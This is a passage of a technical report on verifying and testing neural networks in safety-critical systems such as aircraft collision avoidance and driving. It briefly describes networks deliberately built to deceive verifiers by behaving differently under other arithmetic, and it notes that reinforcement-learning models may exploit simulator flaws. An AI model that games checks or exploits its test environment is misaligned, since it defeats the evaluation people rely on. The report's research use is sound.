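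Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. At three of them, the advisory stayed the same for every change up to 0.1, the largest they tried. At the other two, this held only up to a limit between 0.025 and 0.05. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the changes covered. For one input, it rose from 6 seconds for changes up to 0.01 to four hours for changes up to 0.1.

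Verifiers have become much better since then. VNN-COMP uses the same ten properties and applies the first four to all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems. In 2026, three verifiers solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### ACAS Xu over a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, and none is about collisions. The safety of an encounter depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves after each, so a guarantee of safety has to include the equations of motion, as *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, that paper also introduced two open-source imitations, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, for others to study. An early closed-loop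 proof for HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time, even with the speeds of both aircraft fixed.

Bak and Tran attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 original networks at all their design speeds. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carries out every turn instantly and exactly. These assumptions favour the system. Real conditions are harder, so it should at least be safe under these. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter began with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart.

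Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the vertical separation was changing. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Discard the points where the network would have issued a different advisory from the one that leads to the collision.
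4. Repeat from the remaining states. If nothing remains, no encounter ends in that cell. If the search gets back to a separation of 10 nautical miles, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

This analysis covers a modified system that rounds its inputs before passing them to the network, so whenever Bak and Tran found a path to a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

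They had their first collisions in under a minute, and the original networks collided too. In one case the aircraft was flying slowly and the intruder fast. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was already too late. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, a fast intruder was overtaking, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that took it back into danger. Without the system there would have been no collision. Developers often judge such systems by how much they reduce total collisions in simulation, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions itself.

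A third case involved a relatively slow intruder and lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft and the intruder's measured direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the switch.

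They then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved that the rounded-input version never allows a collision when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. Those speeds, roughly 680 to 820 mph, are faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof has little practical use. The proof failed at slightly lower speeds, and the original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second.

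To test whether random simulation would have found the same problems, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of two situations, drawing starting conditions evenly from the whole operating range. Batches averaged 17.07 unsafe paths when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. That is seven unsafe paths in total, so at least 93 of the 100 batches found none. The random runs also missed more extreme cases. In the 150 million same-altitude encounters, no unsafe path had the aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882.

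These figures are not accident rates, because real traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. An earlier study with realistic encounters and noisy sensors estimated the probability of a near collision at about $10^{-4}$, but it could not separate collisions caused by noise from those caused by the system. Bak and Tran's analysis had no noise, so the collisions they found were caused by the system. Their results apply to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, and these collisions may not occur in later versions.

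### Safety without a time limit

Many closed-loop verifiers work forwards from the starting conditions and stop after a fixed time, often seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that this is not enough for a system such as adaptive cruise control, which should be safe however long the trip lasts. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving facts about programs that control moving things.

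A simplified version of their cruise control example shows the idea. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap between them is $p$, the speed at which it is closing is $v$, and the strongest available braking is $B$. The car can still avoid a crash as long as

$$p > \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

Suppose $B$ is 8 m/s², the gap is closing at 20 metres per second and the controller decides every tenth of a second. The car then needs a gap of more than 25 metres to avoid a crash. If the gap is 26 metres and the car coasts, the gap shrinks to 24 metres by the next decision and a crash is unavoidable. If the car brakes fully, the gap shrinks to 24.04 metres, but the closing speed falls to 19.2 metres per second, for which 23.04 metres is enough. The controller may therefore brake fully at 26 metres but may not coast.

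The argument then needs two proofs. The first, constructed with a theorem prover, concerns only the physics and shows that any controller that always picks an allowed action will keep the inequality true forever. In the second, a verifier shows that the network picks an allowed action in every state that satisfies the inequality. This is a property of a single decision, like those that Katz and colleagues checked, so the verifier doesn't have to track the car over time. The squared term is the main difficulty, because standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues replace the curves with straight-line approximations and check any resulting counterexample exactly.

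They applied this to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, using networks with 270 ReLUs each. For intruding aircraft in level flight, they proved that two of the networks are safe, the ones used after an advisory of "do not climb" or "do not descend". They found the other six networks they analysed unsafe. In one example, the pilot is following an instruction to climb when the network's advisory changes to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide 6 seconds later. For each unsafe network, they listed every unsafe region of inputs, between about 5,000 and 49,000 regions per network. Developers could use these regions to retrain the network or to decide when a fallback controller should take over. The two safety proofs do not extend to intruders that are climbing or descending, for which the researchers also found counterexamples.

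Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

All these proofs depend on a model of the surroundings. The cruise control proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes, so it does not cover what happens if it does. Engineers can add braking to the model, then wet roads, worn tyres and delayed sensors, but each addition makes the proof harder, and somebody has to think of it first. For aircraft at high altitude, a few equations describe most of what matters. Nobody can write equations for what a cyclist will do next, so there is no comparable model of a city street.

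### The ideal network and the deployed one

Verifiers normally analyse the function a network would compute in exact arithmetic, but the network in the car computes it with rounding errors. Many verifiers already account for rounding errors in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier can still give a wrong result for the deployed network, even if it bounds the exact output perfectly.

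The reason is that computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and the result of a sum then depends on the order of the terms. In the common 64-bit format,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

In the first sum, the 1 is lost because it is too small relative to $2^{53}$. A network's layers consist largely of long sums, and the order in which a chip adds them up depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes at once. On parallel processors, the order can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues proved that if a verifier calculates its bounds using one order of addition, some sums will fall outside those bounds when added in another order. They suspect that finding the worst possible order is computationally intractable in general.

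To show that this matters, they modified an image classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. The altered networks classified about 98 per cent of test images correctly in some environments and almost none in others. In one case, the result depended on whether the network processed images one at a time or ten at a time. All the verifiers they tested missed two of the alterations, including one that depended on precision.

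Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything similar. The alteration that was hardest to detect never took effect in any of the eight environments they tried. In a normal network, rounding mostly matters for inputs close to a decision boundary, and a safety margin can cover those. For example, if a car brakes when a score reaches 0.5 and engineers prove that the ideal score is at least 0.6, the car will also brake when the chip computes the score, provided that the chip's error never exceeds 0.1. That limit on the error must also be proved. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation can do this for hardware that always adds in the same order, by following that order and the chip's exact rounding rules.

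Other remedies change the network instead of the proof. One is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of the same small step. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available space, so the remaining rounding errors are easier to bound. Szász and colleagues mention it as a promising route to proofs that hold in deployment.

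Bak and Tran rounded the network's inputs. If designers build this rounding into the product, the network can receive only a finite number of different inputs, and engineers can run the real network on every one. They don't need to analyse its layers, so the method works for any type or size of network. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly. The method is practical only when the network takes few inputs, such as five numbers, because a camera can produce far too many different images to test.

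### How large a network can be

The VNN-COMP contest is the best guide to what verifiers can handle. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The table gives the best result by any verifier on some of that year's tasks, as Ladner and colleagues report it.

| Task | Parameters per network | Numbers in each input | Problems | Solved by the best verifier |
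|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Recognising malicious software | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| Managing power flow in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 99% |
| Classifying photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
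| Classifying photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The percentages for photographs are lower partly because the organisers of those tasks removed the easiest images. Still, the networks are small by current standards. One task uses vision transformers, which are common in modern image recognition, but their designers limited them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

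The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the input region matters at least as much. Several verifiers solved 99 of 100 problems about a camera moving through a room, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moved only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Teuber and colleagues wanted guarantees over the whole input range and could handle 270 ReLUs. They note that verifiers of local robustness can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands, but only over tiny fractions of the input space.

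Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this tends to lower its accuracy. In one 2026 task, networks sorted small photographs into ten classes. When developers trained them for robustness to brightness changes of up to 2/255 of the full range in each pixel, the networks classified about 84 per cent of images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the classification was both correct and robust for between 60 and 66 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range, accuracy fell to 57 per cent and the proven share to 35 per cent, which would be too low for a pedestrian detector to be useful.

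Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool in a verification contest and one from the winner. When verifiers disagreed about a property, the organisers accepted a violation only if a verifier supplied a valid counterexample, which is easy to check by running the network on it. The result of that check can depend on the hardware. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the 2026 contest checked all counterexamples in a single reference environment.

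A false claim of proof is harder to catch, because it provides no input to run the network on. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check, which would also reduce the need to trust the verifier's developers. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

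Larger and more reliable verifiers would not solve the problem of specifying what a camera-based network should detect. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is directly ahead" is a simple condition on two or three of the inputs. For the braking network, nobody can write a condition on the pixels that defines a pedestrian, which is the missing specification that Adelard described. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled, but a proof that covers slight changes to that image's pixels does not cover the same pedestrian a step further to the left.

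Some researchers get around this by attaching a second network that generates images. In one VNN-COMP task, a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator turns four numbers into a picture: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values representing changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then state a property in terms of position and heading, and a verifier can check it for the two networks combined. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but testing is needed to determine how well those images match what the camera will see on a real taxiway.

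## Testing on sampled data and in simulation

No useful proof exists for most camera-based networks, so engineers run them on a sample of inputs and infer how often they will fail in service.

### How many trials without a failure

If engineers draw $n$ inputs independently from the operational profile, the chance that an algorithm with failure probability $p$ gets them all right is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, they need enough trials that an algorithm as bad as $p$ would get through without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

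$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test plan allows one failure. The same arithmetic gives the number of miles a car would have to drive on public roads to support a claim about its failure rate.

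The rule assumes that each trial is independent of the others. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in less than 17 minutes of one drive, and those images may show the same few pedestrians repeatedly. The inputs must also come from the operational profile, and somebody must recognise every failure, which for images usually means labelling them all correctly. The algorithm must also stay the same. If developers find a failure and retrain the network until it passes the same 30,000 images, the second result is weak evidence because they have fitted the network to the test. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* therefore requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning.

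### When the mix of conditions changes

A test can satisfy all these assumptions and still mislead once the mix of conditions changes, as with the detector in a car often driven at night. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters in clear weather and 1 of 1,000 in rain. If rain accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, the overall rate is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-5} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{-5}$$

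In a wetter region, where rain accounts for 20 per cent, the same detector has a rate about ten times worse:

$$0.80 \times 10^{-5} + 0.20 \times 10^{-3} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

A test of 30,000 encounters with the original mix would include only about 300 in rain, and it would have a 55 per cent chance of finding no failures. If it found none, the engineers could correctly claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, but the detector would fail at twice that rate in the wetter region. Running more trials with the original mix would only measure the original rate more precisely. Testing rain separately works much better, since 3,000 rainy encounters have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure, but the engineers would need to suspect that rain matters before they could plan such a test.

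### From a model's errors to a system's hazards

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, even though mistaking a red traffic light for green may cause a crash, while mistaking green for red mostly causes delay. It can also mislead when the object to be detected is rare. If 1 per cent of images contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is 99 per cent accurate.

Engineers therefore need to work out which errors contribute to a hazard and how many the system can tolerate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to spot the sign anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this permitted probability among the possible causes using a fault tree, a diagram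 that traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. The sign detector's share is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. Giving a trained model a failure probability departs from standard practice in aviation, where engineers normally leave software out of these calculations.

The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability $q$, the chance of missing the sign is

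$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} q^i (1-q)^{12-i}$$

This meets the target if $q$ is at most about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten would be good enough, because the system would then miss only about 1 sign in 20,000.

Successive images of one sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. A network that missed 10 per cent of signs in all 12 images and detected the rest in every image would meet the per-image requirement, but the system would miss 500 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai defends the calculation as a way to set requirements and says that engineers must verify them on real image sequences. The per-image rate alone is therefore little evidence of safety. By the zero-failure rule, direct evidence for the target would require about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. The calculation also omits false alarms,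 so a detector that always reported a sign would pass.

### What a bound on generalisation promises

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's error rate on new inputs can differ from its error rate on data the developers have. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to $n$ independent examples from the operational profile. The chance that the measured rate is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

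$$2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.012 and a permitted chance of 1 in 1,000, Pai calculates that 26,393 examples are needed. This version of the bound works for test data that had no part in choosing the model. A bound on training data has to cover every model that training could have picked, because training picks the parameters that do well on those particular examples. Pai nevertheless suggests using this version to size the training set too.

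This makes the simplest bounds useless for large networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. If the developers train it on a million examples, multiplying the probability above by the number of settings gives an $\epsilon$ of about 3.3. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate on new inputs is within 330 percentage points of the training error, and the two can never differ by more than 100. Researchers have derived much tighter bounds, but for large networks a measurement on fresh test data is usually far more informative. Both the bounds and the measurement assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

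### Weighting failures by how often their inputs occur

A random sample of tests contains few failures if the algorithm is any good. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to extract more from the data by dividing the space of inputs into small cells. Let $Op_i$ be the share of operational inputs that fall into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The failure probability is then

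$$\lambda = \sum_{i} Op_i \, \lambda_i$$

The worked example is a classifier that sorts points in a unit square into two classes. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, and assume that every point in a cell has the same correct label. They estimate $Op_i$ by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density. They estimate $\lambda_i$ by testing random points in the cell and measuring the proportion that the classifier gets wrong. This resembles checking local robustness, except that a verifier would look for a single counterexample. A proof that covers part of a cell can also give a conservative value for $\lambda_i$.

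The estimated failure probability was 0.49 per cent. A plain average over the cells gave a lower figure, 0.30 per cent, because the classifier erred mostly near the border between the classes, where real inputs were also most common. On held-out test points, the error rate was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues interpret the low average over cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. The method may also miss errors in cells without data, where it takes the classifier's majority answer as correct. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failure there. Dong and colleagues state that they assume the classifier does better than chance in every cell.

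Images have too many cells to examine them all. With cells of the same width, an input of only ten numbers would need about $10^{24}$. For small images, Dong and colleagues train a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the density of these compressed images, and examine a random selection of cells. Errors within a cell can be very rare, so they use multilevel splitting, which treats a one-in-a-million event as six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This can reduce the number of simulations needed from millions to thousands.

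Dong and colleagues also tried networks trained on deliberately disturbed images. For a set of small photographs, this lowered the estimated failure probability but raised the ordinary test error from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. Which network is safer depends on the operational profile, which includes how often such disturbances occur in service. They assume that their data represent this profile, but concede that developers usually balance training data between classes.

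### Measures of coverage

Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the program their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run, and branch coverage is the share of decisions that have gone each way. A gap in coverage reveals code that was written for a purpose but has not been tested. Testers learn almost nothing from these measures when the program is a neural network, because a single image runs nearly all the code.

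Some replacements concern the inputs. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests sorting situations by features such as weather, road type and traffic, then checking which combinations the tests include. Ten features with four values each give about a million combinations but only 720 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. Those tests might still miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and a cyclist are combined, and they will miss any failure that depends on a feature nobody listed. The club also recommends testing the negation of a requirement, for instance with images that definitely contain no pedestrian.

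Other measures concern the network's internals, such as the share of neurons, or of combinations of neurons, that at least one test has activated. The club considers combinations more informative than single neurons but doesn't consider either measure equivalent to code coverage. Programmers use branches to separate cases they mean to treat differently, whereas nobody assigned a meaning to a neuron's activation. Tests could activate every neuron without including any wheelchair users. Covering every combination is infeasible, since even an ACAS Xu network has up to $2^{300}$ of them. Coverage can therefore show that a test set is too narrow, but not that the network is reliable.

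### Looking for failures in simulation

Simulators can stage situations that would be too rare or dangerous to arrange on a road, but they do not remove the statistical problem. By the zero-failure rule, a claim of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours to support. Engineers have to choose what to simulate, because even 10,000 simulated aircraft flying in real time would need 34 years to complete those hours.

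One way to test a driving model is to run it on a library of dangerous scenarios. *Centaur* (2025) introduces navsafe, a library made by taking types of dangerous situation from NHTSA's crash material, searching recorded driving for matching moments and having people check the results. NavSafe-∞ has 280 scenarios in 28 categories, and *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that one driving model succeeded in 29 per cent of them. Such libraries deliberately contain more danger than ordinary traffic, so this figure does not estimate how often the model fails on the road. Ordinary recordings contain few near-crashes, so *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes a way to turn these recordings into scenarios in which another road user is on a collision course.

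Adaptive search uses the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones. Suppose a simulated pedestrian can step out at various distances and walking speeds. The search program records how narrowly the car misses in each run, tries values near those that gave the narrowest misses, and continues until the car hits the pedestrian. This can find a failure in far fewer runs than random sampling. It works less well if failures occur without near misses, for example if the network fails to detect a pedestrian only when they wear one particular coat. A search that finds no failures also proves little. Bak and Tran's backward analysis of ACAS Xu, for example, found collisions that random simulation had missed. When a search does find failures, it doesn't determine how often they would occur.

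Importance sampling can estimate that frequency. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then reduce the weight of each result to compensate. If $P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in use and $Q(x)$ how often they simulate it, the estimate from $n$ simulations is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_j \text{ fails}] \, \frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}$$

If half of 100,000 simulated encounters are in rain, the detector that fails far more often in rain will fail in about 50 of the rainy ones. Rain makes up 1 per cent of real encounters but 50 per cent of simulated ones, so each of these failures has a weight of 0.02, and together they add up to 1. In clear weather, the engineers should expect half a failure on average, with a weight of 1.98, which adds about 1 more. The total of about 2 in 100,000 matches the true rate. The engineers can also reuse the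 same runs for the wetter region by changing the weights. But importance sampling gives precise estimates only for the dangers that engineers knew to simulate more often. A single run will find either no clear-weather failures or one or more that count for nearly 2 each, so the clear-weather half of the estimate is very uncertain.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Simulating a camera view for every moment of a drive takes a lot of computing, so developers often test driving models in open loop, feeding the model recorded images and comparing its output with what the human driver did. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) was among the first studies to measure how well such tests predict actual driving performance. The researchers trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, an open-source simulator, and compared each model's steering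 error on recorded images with its success in completing trips.

Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most trials and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake in a turn could cause a crash but barely raise the average error. Adding images from cameras that faced 30 degrees to either side raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because these images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course.

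Later researchers mostly replaced steering angles with planned paths, and measured how far the model's path was from the human driver's. This distance is no better a guide to how well a model drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compiled published results for seven models and found no significant relationship between this distance and driving scores in the CARLA simulator. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a distance measure can also penalise good alternatives to the human's path.

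NAVSIM, now the main open-loop benchmark, instead checks whether a model's plan for the next four seconds would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. The two rankings of eight models agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90). NAVSIM's progress score predicted driving scores much better (0.83) than its collision score did (0.45). SafeDrive, which avoided collisions best, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also write that the scoring rules behind these results record slow driving separately, so the explanation is doubtful. Eight models are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

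Agreement is also easier to find among similar models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, compares versions of one design trained with different amounts of compute. Closed-loop failures fell steadily as compute increased, following the same pattern as open-loop error.

A newer version of NAVSIM is meant to measure recovery from mistakes without a full simulation. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) test the model on the original images and on images generated in advance from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was four seconds later. They give most weight to the positions closest to where the model's first plan would have taken the car. Across 83 planning programs, the new score accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent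 for the best single-stage version. However, the programs received perfect information about the road and other vehicles in the closed-loop runs, so the comparison did not test whether errors in vision build up.

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that vision-based models with excellent NAVSIM scores often fail to complete turns in simulation. They collected 269 turns from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild real streets from recordings and generate a new camera view wherever the model drives. On NAVSIM's examples of turns, four leading models produced a successful plan 86 to 95 per cent of the time. When the same models drove in the simulators, they completed 9 to 68 per cent of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the scoring was more lenient.

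| Model | NAVSIM score (first version) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | none | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' model | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
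| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles for which the model was at fault, and most models did far better on straight roads than on turns. Gao and colleagues intervened in the simulations to find the cause. In turns that three of the models normally passed, they rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. This made between a fifth and a third of the turns fail, depending on the model, but only when the rotation was in one direction. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. They also took failed turns and corrected each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, and about half of the turns then succeeded. Corrections of the same size in random directions made hardly any of them succeed. A small heading error inside the junction can therefore determine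 whether a turn succeeds, and the model can never make that error in an open-loop test.

Gao and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the parameters of a lane-keeping model that initially passed 19 per cent of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded driving raised the pass rate to 51 per cent. They then let the model drive in AlpaSim and trained it on the correct responses to the situations its own driving led to, which raised the rate to 76 per cent. A further round taught it to recover from deliberate pushes off course. It then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without this data, but it completed no more turns on any of the three simulators.

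### How far simulated results carry over

Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator and the software around the model. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's standard controller often discards the model's steering and aims for a point on the planned route. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When they stopped this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20 and it completed none of the routes, while VAD scored 52 either way. A simple program that ignored all the sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered along the route scored 49 under the standard rules. Ten routes are a small sample, but if a program that ignores the sensors scores nearly as well as two well-known models, the benchmark is poor evidence that either model uses its sensors effectively. Bench2Drive's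 comfort score was also misleading because it rewarded cars for standing still. Across eight models, its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97.

Results from different simulators also often conflict. WA-JEPA passed 68 per cent of the turns in HUGSIM and 9 per cent in AlpaSim. The turns differed, so some variation is natural, but at least one of these figures must poorly predict how the model would turn on ordinary roads. Models did best on simulators that their developers had used. The five models with such a simulator passed 64 per cent of turns there and 36 per cent elsewhere. Even developers who never train on a benchmark's scenes may choose the version of their model that scores best on it, which weakens the score as independent evidence.

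Replaying a human's recorded drive is one way to check the simulator. In Odyssey, 11 per cent of the recorded turns counted as leaving the road. Either the drivers crossed the edge, or the simulated edge was in the wrong place. In HUGSIM, 12 per cent of the human drives ended in collisions, because the simulator adds vehicles that were not there during the original drive and a recording cannot react to them.

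*Physical AI* (2026) lists ways to find out why a simulator and reality differ. Engineers can put a real and a simulated machine in matching positions and compare their sensor readings, including any delay. They can break results down by condition to see whether failures cluster in situations training did not cover. They can also check whether outcomes the simulator counts as successes would also be successes in reality. Differences that look minor in a single image matter more in closed loop. The Safety Critical Systems Club adds that a model trained by reinforcement learning may exploit flaws in its simulator. Testing in a second simulator could expose this, though that simulator would be expensive to build and maintain.

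Evidence from real vehicles is much scarcer. Dong and colleagues, for example, tested an object detector for an underwater vehicle in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank and expected the results to hold in the real tank. Codevilla and colleagues thought the weak link between open-loop error and driving performance would probably also exist on real roads, but they were unsure whether their detailed correlations would hold there and called for a similar study with physical vehicles. The later comparisons by Cao, Wang, Gao and their colleagues were also run only in simulation. They show that open-loop scores can badly overstate how well a model drives in simulation, but not how accurately simulated scores predict driving on the road.

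## Experiments on what training leaves undetermined

Two networks can get the same score on a test set and behave differently on the road, as when one responds to people and the other to the stripes of zebra crossings. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing something, for example by showing them a person on a road without a crossing. In many experiments on learned algorithms, researchers likewise hold the ordinary test score fixed, change one thing (a random number in training, an extra input or an object in the scene) and check whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the score left that behaviour undetermined, and developers could not have known from the score alone which behaviour they were getting.

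### Models that differ only in their random seed

Software that trains a neural network sets some parameters to random starting values and shuffles the training examples. A number called the seed determines those values and the order of the examples. Developers usually have no reason to prefer one seed to another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

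One example is a simple epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. If the rate is 0.2 a day, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both fit the counts. With the first pair, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5 per cent. The forecast depends on the parameter values from which the fitting program starts.

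Neural networks, which have far more parameters, have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost useless for predicting how it would rank on the pixelated ones.

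They then examined two medical systems designed for real use. For the first, they trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The ten AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007, allowing for the new camera's smaller sample of 287 images against 3,712). The probabilities from two of the networks were about equally reliable on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

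The other system classifies skin conditions. Across ten copies, accuracy on one of four skin types varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while the variation on the other three could have been sampling noise. One such result in four is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory. The retinal result is firmer, though it comes from a single new camera.

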